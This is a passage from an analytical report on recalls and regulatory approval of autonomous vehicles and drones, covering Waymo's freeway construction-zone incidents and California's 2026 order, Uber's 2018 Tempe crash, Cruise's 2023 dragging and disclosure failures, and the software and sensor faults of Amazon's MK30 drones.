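Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports these figures from the company's next recall documents.

Two incidents on consecutive days received the most attention. A DMV spokesman gave their dates in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars drive across the lanes to hold back traffic. According to Freedom Bunker, the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from the road, and several officers had to block the robotaxi with their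 cars before it stayed back. Rivers adds that it drove briefly on the shoulder.

A traffic break is a difficult case for the June update because it has no cones, it moves, and no map can show it in advance. As Waymo described it, the update improved the response to emergency vehicles only where a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280.

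It is hard to tell how much the update helped with ordinary closures. Waymo's June report lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and mentions "other events" without counting them. The later documents list 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The totals are similar, but Waymo had added freeway service in Austin in September and was running more cars, so the rate per mile may have fallen. But the cars spent part of the spring under a restriction, which would have kept the earlier total down. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many closures its cars met in each period.

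The recall documents give no incident dates between 25 June and 1 October. If there were no incidents in that time, the cars had gone 14 weeks without one, and anyone judging the fix at the end of September would probably have called it a success. The later failures might have come from a new software release, more roadworks or freeways that the cars had not driven before. They might also have come from a fault that was there all along but was too rare to appear over the summer.

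Waymo also responded more slowly than it had in the spring. In May the committee had restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the Bay Area works. On 9 November, four days after the Burlingame incident, Waymo still had cars on freeways, and three of them entered closed lanes.

### California's order

Companies need permits from the DMV to run driverless cars in California, so the department can stop a company by suspending its permits. It did this to Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, in 2023, taking all of Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads. Rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let it impose narrower restrictions on a driverless fleet for public safety, according to Freedom Bunker. They also let police cite a company when its cars break traffic laws.

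The DMV used the narrower power on 11 November. It found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working. The order covers passenger service and driverless testing on every freeway in the state, but Waymo may continue on other streets. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the DMV would have had to choose between leaving the cars on the freeways and ending a service that works reasonably well elsewhere. A regulator facing that choice may well wait too long to act.

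The order has no end date and remains in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions". CBS News reports that the company must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will then review the corrections and decide whether freeway driving can resume. The DMV also pointed out that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective actions for similar incidents in May.

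The public learned of the order on 17 November, six days after it took effect. Waymo then announced that it had also paused freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It did not say when that pause began.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each appears to cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One recall, 26E086, concerns the closed lanes and includes Waymo's sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth-generation system it had recalled in June. A spokesperson described the two recalls as "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo's cars were already off freeways when it filed the closed-lane recall. As of 30 November, the company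 was still working on the remedy.

### Who decides when the cars can return

Waymo's restrictions and the DMV's order both kept cars away from a hazard while engineers worked on a fix. They differ mainly in who must approve the cars' return.

| Restriction | Condition for lifting it | Who judges the evidence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood limits, from 20 April | None published | Waymo | Wherever Waymo identifies a higher flood risk |
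| Freeway pause, from 19 May | Root causes found and addressed | Waymo | All of Waymo's freeway markets |
| California's order, from 11 November | Effective corrective actions, demonstrated to the DMV | The DMV | California |
| Waymo's second freeway pause, November | None published; Waymo is evaluating performance | Waymo | Phoenix, Miami and Austin |

The DMV's condition is hardly more precise than the one Waymo set for itself in May. Neither includes a failure rate or a number of tests. The order is still an improvement because Waymo now has to persuade the DMV, which loses no money while the cars are off the freeways. But the DMV will probably depend on Waymo for most of its evidence, and if it accepts the kind of assurance that satisfied Waymo in June, the result could be the same.

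A numerical test would help. Suppose the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the freeway closures it meets. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without an entry. If 50 test cars each passed ten closures a night, they would reach that number in 60 nights. The closures would have to vary, and the DMV would need a separate test for traffic breaks, which are too rare for cars to meet thousands of them. Police officers could stage some traffic breaks on a closed road.

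Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and Engadget reports that it may do so outside California. Supervised tests are safer for road workers but harder to interpret, because the car might have corrected itself if the specialist had not taken the wheel. Counting every intervention as a failure would be cautious, but it would make the software look worse than it is.

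The order applies only in California, as Potter (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo can therefore lift its own pause in Phoenix, Miami or Austin without the DMV's agreement. It might hesitate, since it would have to explain why software that California still considers a hazard is safe in Arizona, but that pressure comes from publicity and the DMV cannot enforce it. NHTSA has national authority, but its recall procedure does not require Waymo to get approval before the cars return. A road worker in Phoenix thus has less formal protection from the same fault than one in Burlingame.

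### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's main defence is that the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries, and it called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. It also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* offers some outside support. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added cars.

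These figures are a good argument against taking Waymo's cars off the road altogether. If the cars crash much less often than people do, replacing them with human drivers would cause more injuries. The DMV's order is compatible with this argument because it leaves the cars running on ordinary streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week.

An average can hide a serious problem in a rare situation, so we can't conclude from the figures that the cars are safe around freeway works. As an invented example, suppose that freeway works account for 0.1% of a fleet's miles and that people crash equally often everywhere. If the fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers elsewhere, but 50 times as many around the works, its overall rate is still about 90% lower than theirs. Waymo's claim and the DMV's finding could therefore both be true.

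The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety, as it was with the school buses. With only 11 incidents, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per incident is about 24%. A collision at freeway speed with someone on foot would probably be fatal. Road workers have not chosen to ride in a robotaxi or share a lane with one, and they rely on drivers to stay on the other side of the cones.

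An order that restricts freeways also sends cars on longer trips along streets with more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. If Waymo's cars are safer on freeways without roadworks than on streets, a long ban could increase some risks while removing others. The DMV could check this by comparing injury rates per trip before and after 11 November. A small increase in minor crashes might still be worth accepting to prevent a car from hitting a road crew.

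### The officer the car could no longer see

The other November recall, 26E087, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the collision, based on Waymo's filing. An officer signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

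A human driver would normally assume that the instruction still applied after a lorry blocked the view, but the software apparently responded only to what the car could see at that moment. Engineers could correct this by making the car hold its position until an officer waves it on. They would then need a rule for when the officer walks away without doing so, or the car might wait indefinitely.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, about four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall 13 days later, partly because it had been discussing manual traffic control with NHTSA, according to AutoSpies. As with the school buses, every car already had the fix when Waymo filed the recall.

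Protecting people with an interim restriction would have been difficult during those months. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, and it can predict many floods from the weather. It could also avoid some planned events where police direct traffic, such as concerts and football matches. But officers also direct traffic at junctions after a crash or a power cut, and Waymo cannot predict where that will happen. The alternatives were to stop the service or to have each car ask remote assistance before moving off at any junction where it had detected an officer.

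## Uber and Cruise: what changed after two pedestrians were struck

Nobody reported injuries when Waymo's cars passed school buses or drove into closed freeway lanes, but two earlier failures by other companies did much more harm. In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after a human driver had knocked her into its path. Each company wrote new software that it claimed would have handled its crash correctly. Uber returned to public roads nine months after its crash. California suspended Cruise's permit to drive without a human driver on board, partly because of what the company had told officials about the crash, and Cruise never got the permit back.

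### How Uber's car failed in Tempe

Uber's modified Volvo hit the woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. Its automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, according to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It predicted that she would stay put or move along the next lane, and detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

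Uber had programmed the software to wait at that point. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, or until the test driver took over. It did not alert the driver at the start of that second. If hard braking could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car braked hard. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

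Uber had added the delay because it was reasonably worried about false alarms: a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a rear-end crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. But the delay only made sense if the driver was watching the road.

Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, and in Tempe the car had only 1.2 seconds. Removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had started braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. If Uber had also raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, as it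 did afterwards, the impact would have been at a little over 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched both off during automated driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

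Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the brakes would have come on, slightly above the 43 mph that Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking for. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a more convincing test with a real car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

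The test driver was the last safeguard. Uber went from two people per car to one in the autumn of 2017, when a new tablet made it easier to record the software's mistakes. The change also let the company run more cars. On the night of the crash, the driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

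The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber could have dismissed the driver and left the car alone. Instead it had changed all of the following by the time it resumed testing in December 2018:

| At the time of the crash | After the changes |
|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and braking off during automated driving | Both on; Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which brake command takes priority |
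| One-second delay before hard braking, and no hard braking just to soften an impact | No delay; the car brakes hard even if it cannot avoid the crash |
| One person on board, with rare checks of the camera | Two people, and a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds |
| Past positions discarded when the classification changed; no expectation that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk | Past positions kept; the software considers that a pedestrian may cross anywhere |
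| Testing at up to 45 mph on city and country roads | Testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |

Uber also set up a safety department separate from the engineers who develop and test the cars, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. The central reservation where the woman had been walking had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city of Tempe replaced the bricks with rocks.

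### What a replay of the crash can prove

When NTSB investigators asked how the technical changes might have affected the crash, Uber simulated it with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

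That is fairly good evidence about this particular crash. Replay becomes unreliable once a car leaves its recorded path, but here the software completed the most important step, recognising the woman, before the car did anything different. A car braking from 44 mph within Uber's new limits would also stop in just over 30 metres, so the software could have recognised her much later and the car would still have stopped in time.

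The NTSB does not specify whether Uber fed the software the original sensor recordings or a reconstruction of the scene. This matters because the old software had trouble classifying the real woman for several seconds, and a simulated woman with clean edges and a known position might be much easier to classify.

Even a perfect replay is only one test. If it had been a random encounter with a pedestrian, one success would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was at most 95%. Uber's engineers had also had six months to study this case, so the result is even weaker evidence of how the software would respond to a wheelchair user or somebody pushing a pram. Volvo's 20 variations were better in this respect, but they assumed perfect sensors and so left out the part of the problem that Uber's software had failed at.

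Replaying a crash also cannot show how often the new software brakes for nothing, which is the problem Uber had added the delay to avoid. Uber had to test that in ordinary driving with no hazard present. It reported no increase in false alarms at up to 25 mph, but the Tempe car had been going nearly twice as fast, and a false alarm at 45 mph is more dangerous. The replay also could not test whether two people would pay more attention than one.

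### Who approved Uber's return

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor told the state's transport department to suspend the company's testing there. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It also reviewed its safety procedures and commissioned an outside review of them.

Uber did not need approval from any public body to resume testing in Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania's transport department granted it a permit, but the department's permits were voluntary. Uber had also voluntarily sent NHTSA a description of its safety plans in November 2018, but NHTSA neither approved nor rejected such documents.

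Applying for a Pennsylvania permit still involved some scrutiny. Officials there told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their guidance, published four months later. Applicants had to confirm that they met 12 safety criteria and explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive drivers. The department asked all six applicants for more information or clarification before granting a permit. However, it could not have stopped a company from testing without one, so Uber formally authorised its own testing.

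Arizona kept Uber out but did not change its rules for other companies. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, another company could have tested in Tempe as Uber had, with one person on board and no application. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require a safety plan from each company and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. It also asked NHTSA to require the safety descriptions and assess them.

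Whether Uber's changes worked is hard to tell. Before the crash, its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier incidents involved hitting a pedestrian. Because the fault had gone undetected for that long, testing on a one-mile loop at 25 mph was unlikely to reveal it even if it remained. Uber was still testing only on that loop in late 2019, and in early 2021 it sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

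### Cruise's second failure

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car moved to the right and braked hard, but still hit her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The first impact may have been very hard to avoid, but the dragging resulted from a decision by the software, which Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains. After any collision, one part of the software chose between pulling over and staying still, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The woman was lying on the ground in front of the car, and the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it ordered the car to pull over.

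Cruise updated that part of the software and recalled all 950 driverless systems that used it. It claimed that the updated car would have stayed where it was. It installed the update on its test cars, which still had people at the wheel, and promised to install it on the driverless cars before they returned to service. This was safer than what Waymo did with its school-bus correction, when cars kept carrying passengers while they waited for the update. But Cruise did not explain what the update changed. It may have made the car better at recognizing frontal impacts, or made it stay still whenever it was unsure. The second change would protect people in a wider range of crashes.

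Cruise had spent three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to estimate how often the failure might recur. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a longer version of the filing, puts the rate at one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Because the circumstances are so rare, the range is wide, and nobody could have confirmed the repair quickly by watching the cars on the road. By the rule of three, showing that such collisions happen less than once in 10 million miles takes 30 million miles without one, and showing that they happen less than once in 100 million takes 300 million. A fleet covering two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would need 15 weeks to drive 30 million miles and almost three years to drive 300 million.

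The recall changed what Cruise's cars did after a collision, which would not help prevent one, so it also left open whether the cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA was investigating that question after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Clearing the road or staying still

Pulling over after a minor collision makes sense because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance. San Francisco's transport authority complained in January 2023 about driverless cars that stopped unexpectedly and blocked lanes, some for hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency workers and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could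 only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet instead.

These complaints help explain why a car that stayed where it was after every minor collision would have been unwelcome. They did not lead Cruise to create the pull-over feature, because the recalled software dates to October 2021.

However, dragging a trapped person is far worse than blocking a lane for no reason. If it is 100,000 times as harmful, the car should pull over only when the chance that somebody is trapped is below 1 in 100,000. The software might reasonably estimate a chance that low after a bump with another car, but almost never after contact with a pedestrian, especially if the decision depends on a single judgement about which side of the car was hit.

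A sensible rule would therefore be for the car to stay still after any possible contact with a person until somebody has checked, either at the scene or through remote assistance. Remote staff would need a view of the ground close to the car, and they can make mistakes, as one did about the school bus in Austin. A California law passed in 2024 has since made waiting less of a problem by letting emergency officials move a driverless car or direct the company to move it.

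### What Cruise told officials and left out

Cruise met the DMV, NHTSA and San Francisco officials on 3 October. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, including some of those who briefed the officials, according to a summary Cruise later published. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Those giving the briefings had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", expecting the officials to ask questions.

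Relying on the video was a poor way to report a serious injury, even if the intention was honest. Fortune (2024) reported that connection problems prevented Cruise from showing it in some meetings. Where it did play, the dragging was easy to miss, according to two people familiar with the video cited in Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). An official who missed it would have believed that a robotaxi had braked hard for a woman someone else had hit. Cruise gave the press a similar impression. It issued a statement before some of its staff knew about the dragging and did not correct it when they found out, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024).

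The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to a summary by the software engineer Dan Luu, the DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and had not disclosed that the car moved again after the first impact. Cruise said it had meant to show everything. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere.

Cruise and General Motors then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). They criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure, but wrote that the evidence so far "does not establish" that anyone had set out to mislead regulators (quoted in ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). SiliconANGLE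 (2024) reported this as a finding of no intentional deceit, which is a stronger claim than the lawyers made.

When Cruise published the lawyers' report in January 2024, it confirmed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise under DOJ investigation following published report on self-driving taxi accident*. In September 2024 it agreed to a consent order, a binding settlement with NHTSA, accepting a civil penalty for incomplete crash reports and closer supervision of its reporting. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. It accepted a criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while the company keeps to agreed terms. The admission went well beyond what the lawyers hired by Cruise and its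 parent had concluded in January.

The admission also reveals an omission in Cruise's November 2023 recall filing. Cruise described the dragging, which was public by then, and correctly stated that it had reported the crash to NHTSA on 3 October. But it did not disclose that the October report had left out the dragging, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the report was incomplete.

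### Why approval depends on the company's account

The description of a failure determines what an authoriser asks the company to fix. If a robotaxi failed to avoid a woman thrown into its path, a regulator might conclude that no human driver could have done better and ask for no changes. If the car stopped and then drove off with her underneath, the regulator would want to know why, and whether the company's other cars would do the same. Leaving out the dragging therefore hid the fault as well as the injury. Cruise's driverless cars kept operating in California with the same software for 22 days after the crash.

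The NTSB depended heavily on Uber's data too, but it could check much of it. Investigators found that the speeds Uber's system had recorded were consistent with those from Volvo's separate recorders. The test driver said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and records the police obtained from streaming companies showed a programme playing throughout the trip. However, the NTSB had only Uber's own results for the simulation with the new software.

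Before approving a robot's return, a regulator could require similar material. The company would hand over the complete recordings, from before the collision until somebody recovers the vehicle, and a written account of every injury and every movement of the car. The regulator could then compare the two with each other and, ideally, with evidence from police or witnesses. It can keep the raw recordings confidential if companies object that they reveal trade secrets. It would still need staff who can interpret the recordings, and it would usually have to rely on the company to run the new software.

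California's 2018 rules did not require companies with a permit for public service to send the DMV crash reports, although companies sent them anyway. The April 2026 rules require crash reports under every type of permit. They also let a company apply to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem, so the DMV will still start from the company's own account.

Making disclosure a condition of the permit probably gives a company a stronger reason to be honest than the threat of a later fine. Cruise's federal penalties came about a year after the crash and were small for a company of its size. The permit suspension came within weeks and did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November 2023, and the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, in December. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in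 late 2024.

A company that loses its permit may be allowed to test again if it can explain its failure. Pony.ai, another developer, lost its California permit after one of its driverless test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Its software had wrongly treated a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location and shut down. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles, and NHTSA considered the remedy sufficient. By late 2022 the DMV had let the company test again, but with a person behind the wheel.

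## Amazon's delivery drones: sensors, software and the aviation regulator

A delivery drone in the United States needs federal approval before it carries packages, but a robotaxi generally doesn't need federal approval to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can therefore do more than NHTSA before a robot returns to service. The FAA's power made a large difference after two of Amazon's MK30 drones switched off their motors in mid-air: Amazon rewrote software and stopped deliveries for about ten weeks. That power apparently made very little difference after two other MK30s hit a crane, since Amazon changed only its inspections and resumed deliveries within two days.

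The MK30 has six propellers. It takes off vertically, cruises like a small aeroplane and drops a package of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet. The drone can weigh up to 82 pounds, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later test crash.

### Motors off at 217 feet

Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to its landing pad. It was 217 feet up when it cut power to all six propellers. Ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from that height would hit the ground at about 80 mph. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet.

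Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based partly on NTSB documents, explains the failure. It happened in four steps:

1. A software update made the drone's lidar more easily confused by rain. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and the drone used it to estimate its height.
2. As the drones came in to land, the lidar gave false readings.
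3. The software treated those readings as evidence that the drone had touched down.
4. It shut off the motors, which is the right thing to do after a real landing.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the copy of its record on RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The update broke something that had worked before, as did the Waymo release that sent cars past school buses.

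Rain's role is less certain. Amazon reportedly linked the crashes to light drizzle (Engadget, *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*), but the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day (FLYING, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*). A weather station can miss a brief drizzle, so both accounts could be right. If there was no rain, though, engineers who tested the correction only with water might have missed the real trigger.

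Amazon was testing the new software at a closed site, and the crashes injured nobody. To the company's credit, its tests exposed the fault before a drone could fall on a customer's house. Waymo, by contrast, had released faulty software to most of its fleet before it noticed the problem.

### The missing leg switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, used squat switches as well as lidar to check that it had landed. The switches were two metal prongs on its underside that the ground pushed in at touchdown. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed.

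Amazon left the switches off the MK30. It did not explain why, but the MK30, unlike the MK27, was not designed to land in customers' gardens. Removing parts also saves weight and money.

The table compares the MK27's rule with one that relies on lidar alone. In every case the drone is still in the air, so the correct result is to keep the motors on.

| Lidar | First switch | Second switch | Lidar alone | Two out of three |
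|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the air | Not pressed | Not pressed | Motors on | Motors on |
| On the ground (false) | Not pressed | Not pressed | Motors off | Motors on |
| On the ground (false) | Stuck | Not pressed | Motors off | Motors off |
| In the air | Stuck | Stuck | Motors on | Motors off |

The second row matches Pendleton. Nothing was pressing on the underside of a drone at 217 feet, so under the MK27's rule a false lidar reading alone would not have stopped the motors. The last row shows that extra sensors can also cause problems, because two stuck switches would overrule a working lidar.

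Requiring two of three sensors to agree still has a large benefit if the sensors fail independently. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely indicating the ground during a descent. A drone relying on lidar alone would wrongly stop its motors about once in 1,000 descents. The chance of two of the three sensors being wrong is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 1 in 333,000.

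At Pendleton, however, the false readings were not independent, since two drones failed within four minutes. If the conditions and the new software made every lidar reading wrong, a drone with three lidars would crash every time. A drone with one lidar and two switches would crash only if a switch was also wrong, which in the example happens about once in 500 descents. A useful backup therefore has to work differently from the sensor it checks. A second computer would not help either, because it would receive the same false height and shut off the motors too.

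Amazon called Bloomberg's account "misleading". Kate Kudrna, an Amazon spokesperson, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than earlier models and that regulators had reviewed and validated its design.

She has a point, because the MK30 is a different aircraft and nobody has tested it with the old switches. Amazon could also add an independent check without bringing back the switches. The software could compare the lidar with another measure of height, or reject a touchdown that comes a fraction of a second after a reading of 200 feet. But Amazon's correction supports the main criticism. Kudrna said the company now used multiple sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading could not cause an accident. She declined to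 explain how the system works, so outsiders cannot judge whether rain or dust could mislead several of those inputs at once.

### Ten weeks without deliveries

Amazon kept delivering packages for a month after the Pendleton crashes. It paused its commercial flights in Texas and Arizona on 17 January 2025 and said they would resume once its software changes were "completed and approved by the FAA", according to Chain Store Age (2025). The commercial drones may not have had the faulty update, which would explain why Amazon did not stop them sooner.

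Amazon denied that the crashes were the primary reason for the pause. It blamed dust near Phoenix, which could in extremely rare cases make a drone misread its height, and wrote that it had "never experienced an actual safety issue" with the sensor. That may be true of dust on commercial flights. But a wrong height reading had just caused a crash that destroyed a drone at Pendleton, so anyone who knew only Amazon's explanation would have underestimated the danger.

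Another MK30 crashed at Pendleton on 21 February, during the pause. Amazon was testing how the drone lands when it cannot continue safely. Staff had put a cart in the delivery area, and one of them flew a second drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB blamed the MK30's failure to keep clear of the cart but did not explain the second take-off. The test was useful because it combined two hazards, and a drone that passed separate tests with a cart and another aircraft might still fail when avoiding one sent it into the other.

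On 12 March the FAA approved a demonstration test plan for the MK30. The agency told FLYING that the plan "validates numerous software updates, including updates to the altitude sensing systems" (*Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*). The FAA approved a way of showing that the updates worked, and Amazon then flew the tests. Claims Journal describes this as approval of the updates themselves, which goes further than the FAA's wording. Agreeing on the tests first is sensible because the company can't choose the most flattering ones afterwards. The FAA's statement did not include the number of flights or the results needed to pass.

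Amazon announced its return on 31 March, 73 days after the pause began and 19 days after the FAA approved the plan. Both the company and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) said the FAA had cleared the drones for service. The wait for approval was probably much shorter than 73 days, since Amazon was still writing the software when it stopped flying.

The company also cited more than 5,000 test flights. It had given the exact figure, 5,166, as its total for MK30 testing to date while the fleet was still on the ground, so many of those flights probably took place before the new software existed.

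Even 5,166 flights with the final software and no failures would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,700, by the rule of three. Amazon's drones now fly nearly 6,000 times a day, so a rate of 1 in 1,700 would mean three or four crashes a day. Test flights alone can't rule out a much rarer fault, so the FAA also needs to examine the design, including whether one bad reading can stop every motor.

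### What the FAA approves

Most aircraft that carry cargo need an airworthiness certificate. Amazon instead delivers packages under three kinds of federal permission:

- An exemption under section 44807 of Title 49 of the US Code lets a particular drone carry cargo without that certificate, provided Amazon meets certain conditions. UAS Vision's *FAA Issues Part 135 Air Carrier Certificate to Amazon Prime Air* describes the 2020 exemption for the MK27.
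- A Part 135 certificate makes Amazon an air carrier, like a small charter or cargo airline.
- Operations specifications set out what the company may do under that certificate. Amazon needed an amendment to them for its plans in College Station, Texas, which the FAA's *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) examines.

The FAA sent staff to watch nine demonstration flights before it granted the 2020 exemption, which still required the MK27 to stay well away from people, buildings and roads, according to PaxEx.Aero.

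A large change in what the drone can do may require a change to the exemption. In 2023 Amazon asked to use its detect-and-avoid system, the sensors and software that keep a drone away from other aircraft. The FAA published the request in its *Petition for Exemption* (2023). Amazon supplied information about the design and maintenance and flew demonstrations in front of inspectors, according to FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*. After the FAA agreed, remote pilots could oversee flights without observers along the route.

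Operators also keep their own records of changes. In a decision on UPS's drone subsidiary, the FAA noted that the company had already entered software improvements in its configuration control document, which records the version of the aircraft the company flies. The subsidiary still needed the FAA's permission to use those improvements in a new kind of operation.

It is less clear how small a software correction must be for an operator to install it without approval. Under a strict rule, a company might delay a useful repair to avoid another review, but a loose rule could allow an update like the one tested at Pendleton, which may have seemed minor before it stopped the motors.

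### A crane that went up after the morning check

About six months after the fleet's return, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The timeline comes from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent site's copy of the investigators' factual report. The mobile crane arrived at a building site at 5:30 a.m. At 6:58, Amazon's ground crew made a rooftop scan of the area and saw no obstacles. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49.

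Amazon's software plans each route before take-off to avoid the obstacles on its map. Crews normally scanned for obstacles only twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane raised at 8:00 could be missing from the map for about four hours. The crane's operator estimated its height at 197 feet, and the planned route was at about 200 feet.

The drone's own sensors apparently did not make up for the missing information. It was last recorded about 150 feet from the crane, still on its easterly course. At the MK30's top cruising speed of 73 mph, it would have covered that distance in about 1.4 seconds.

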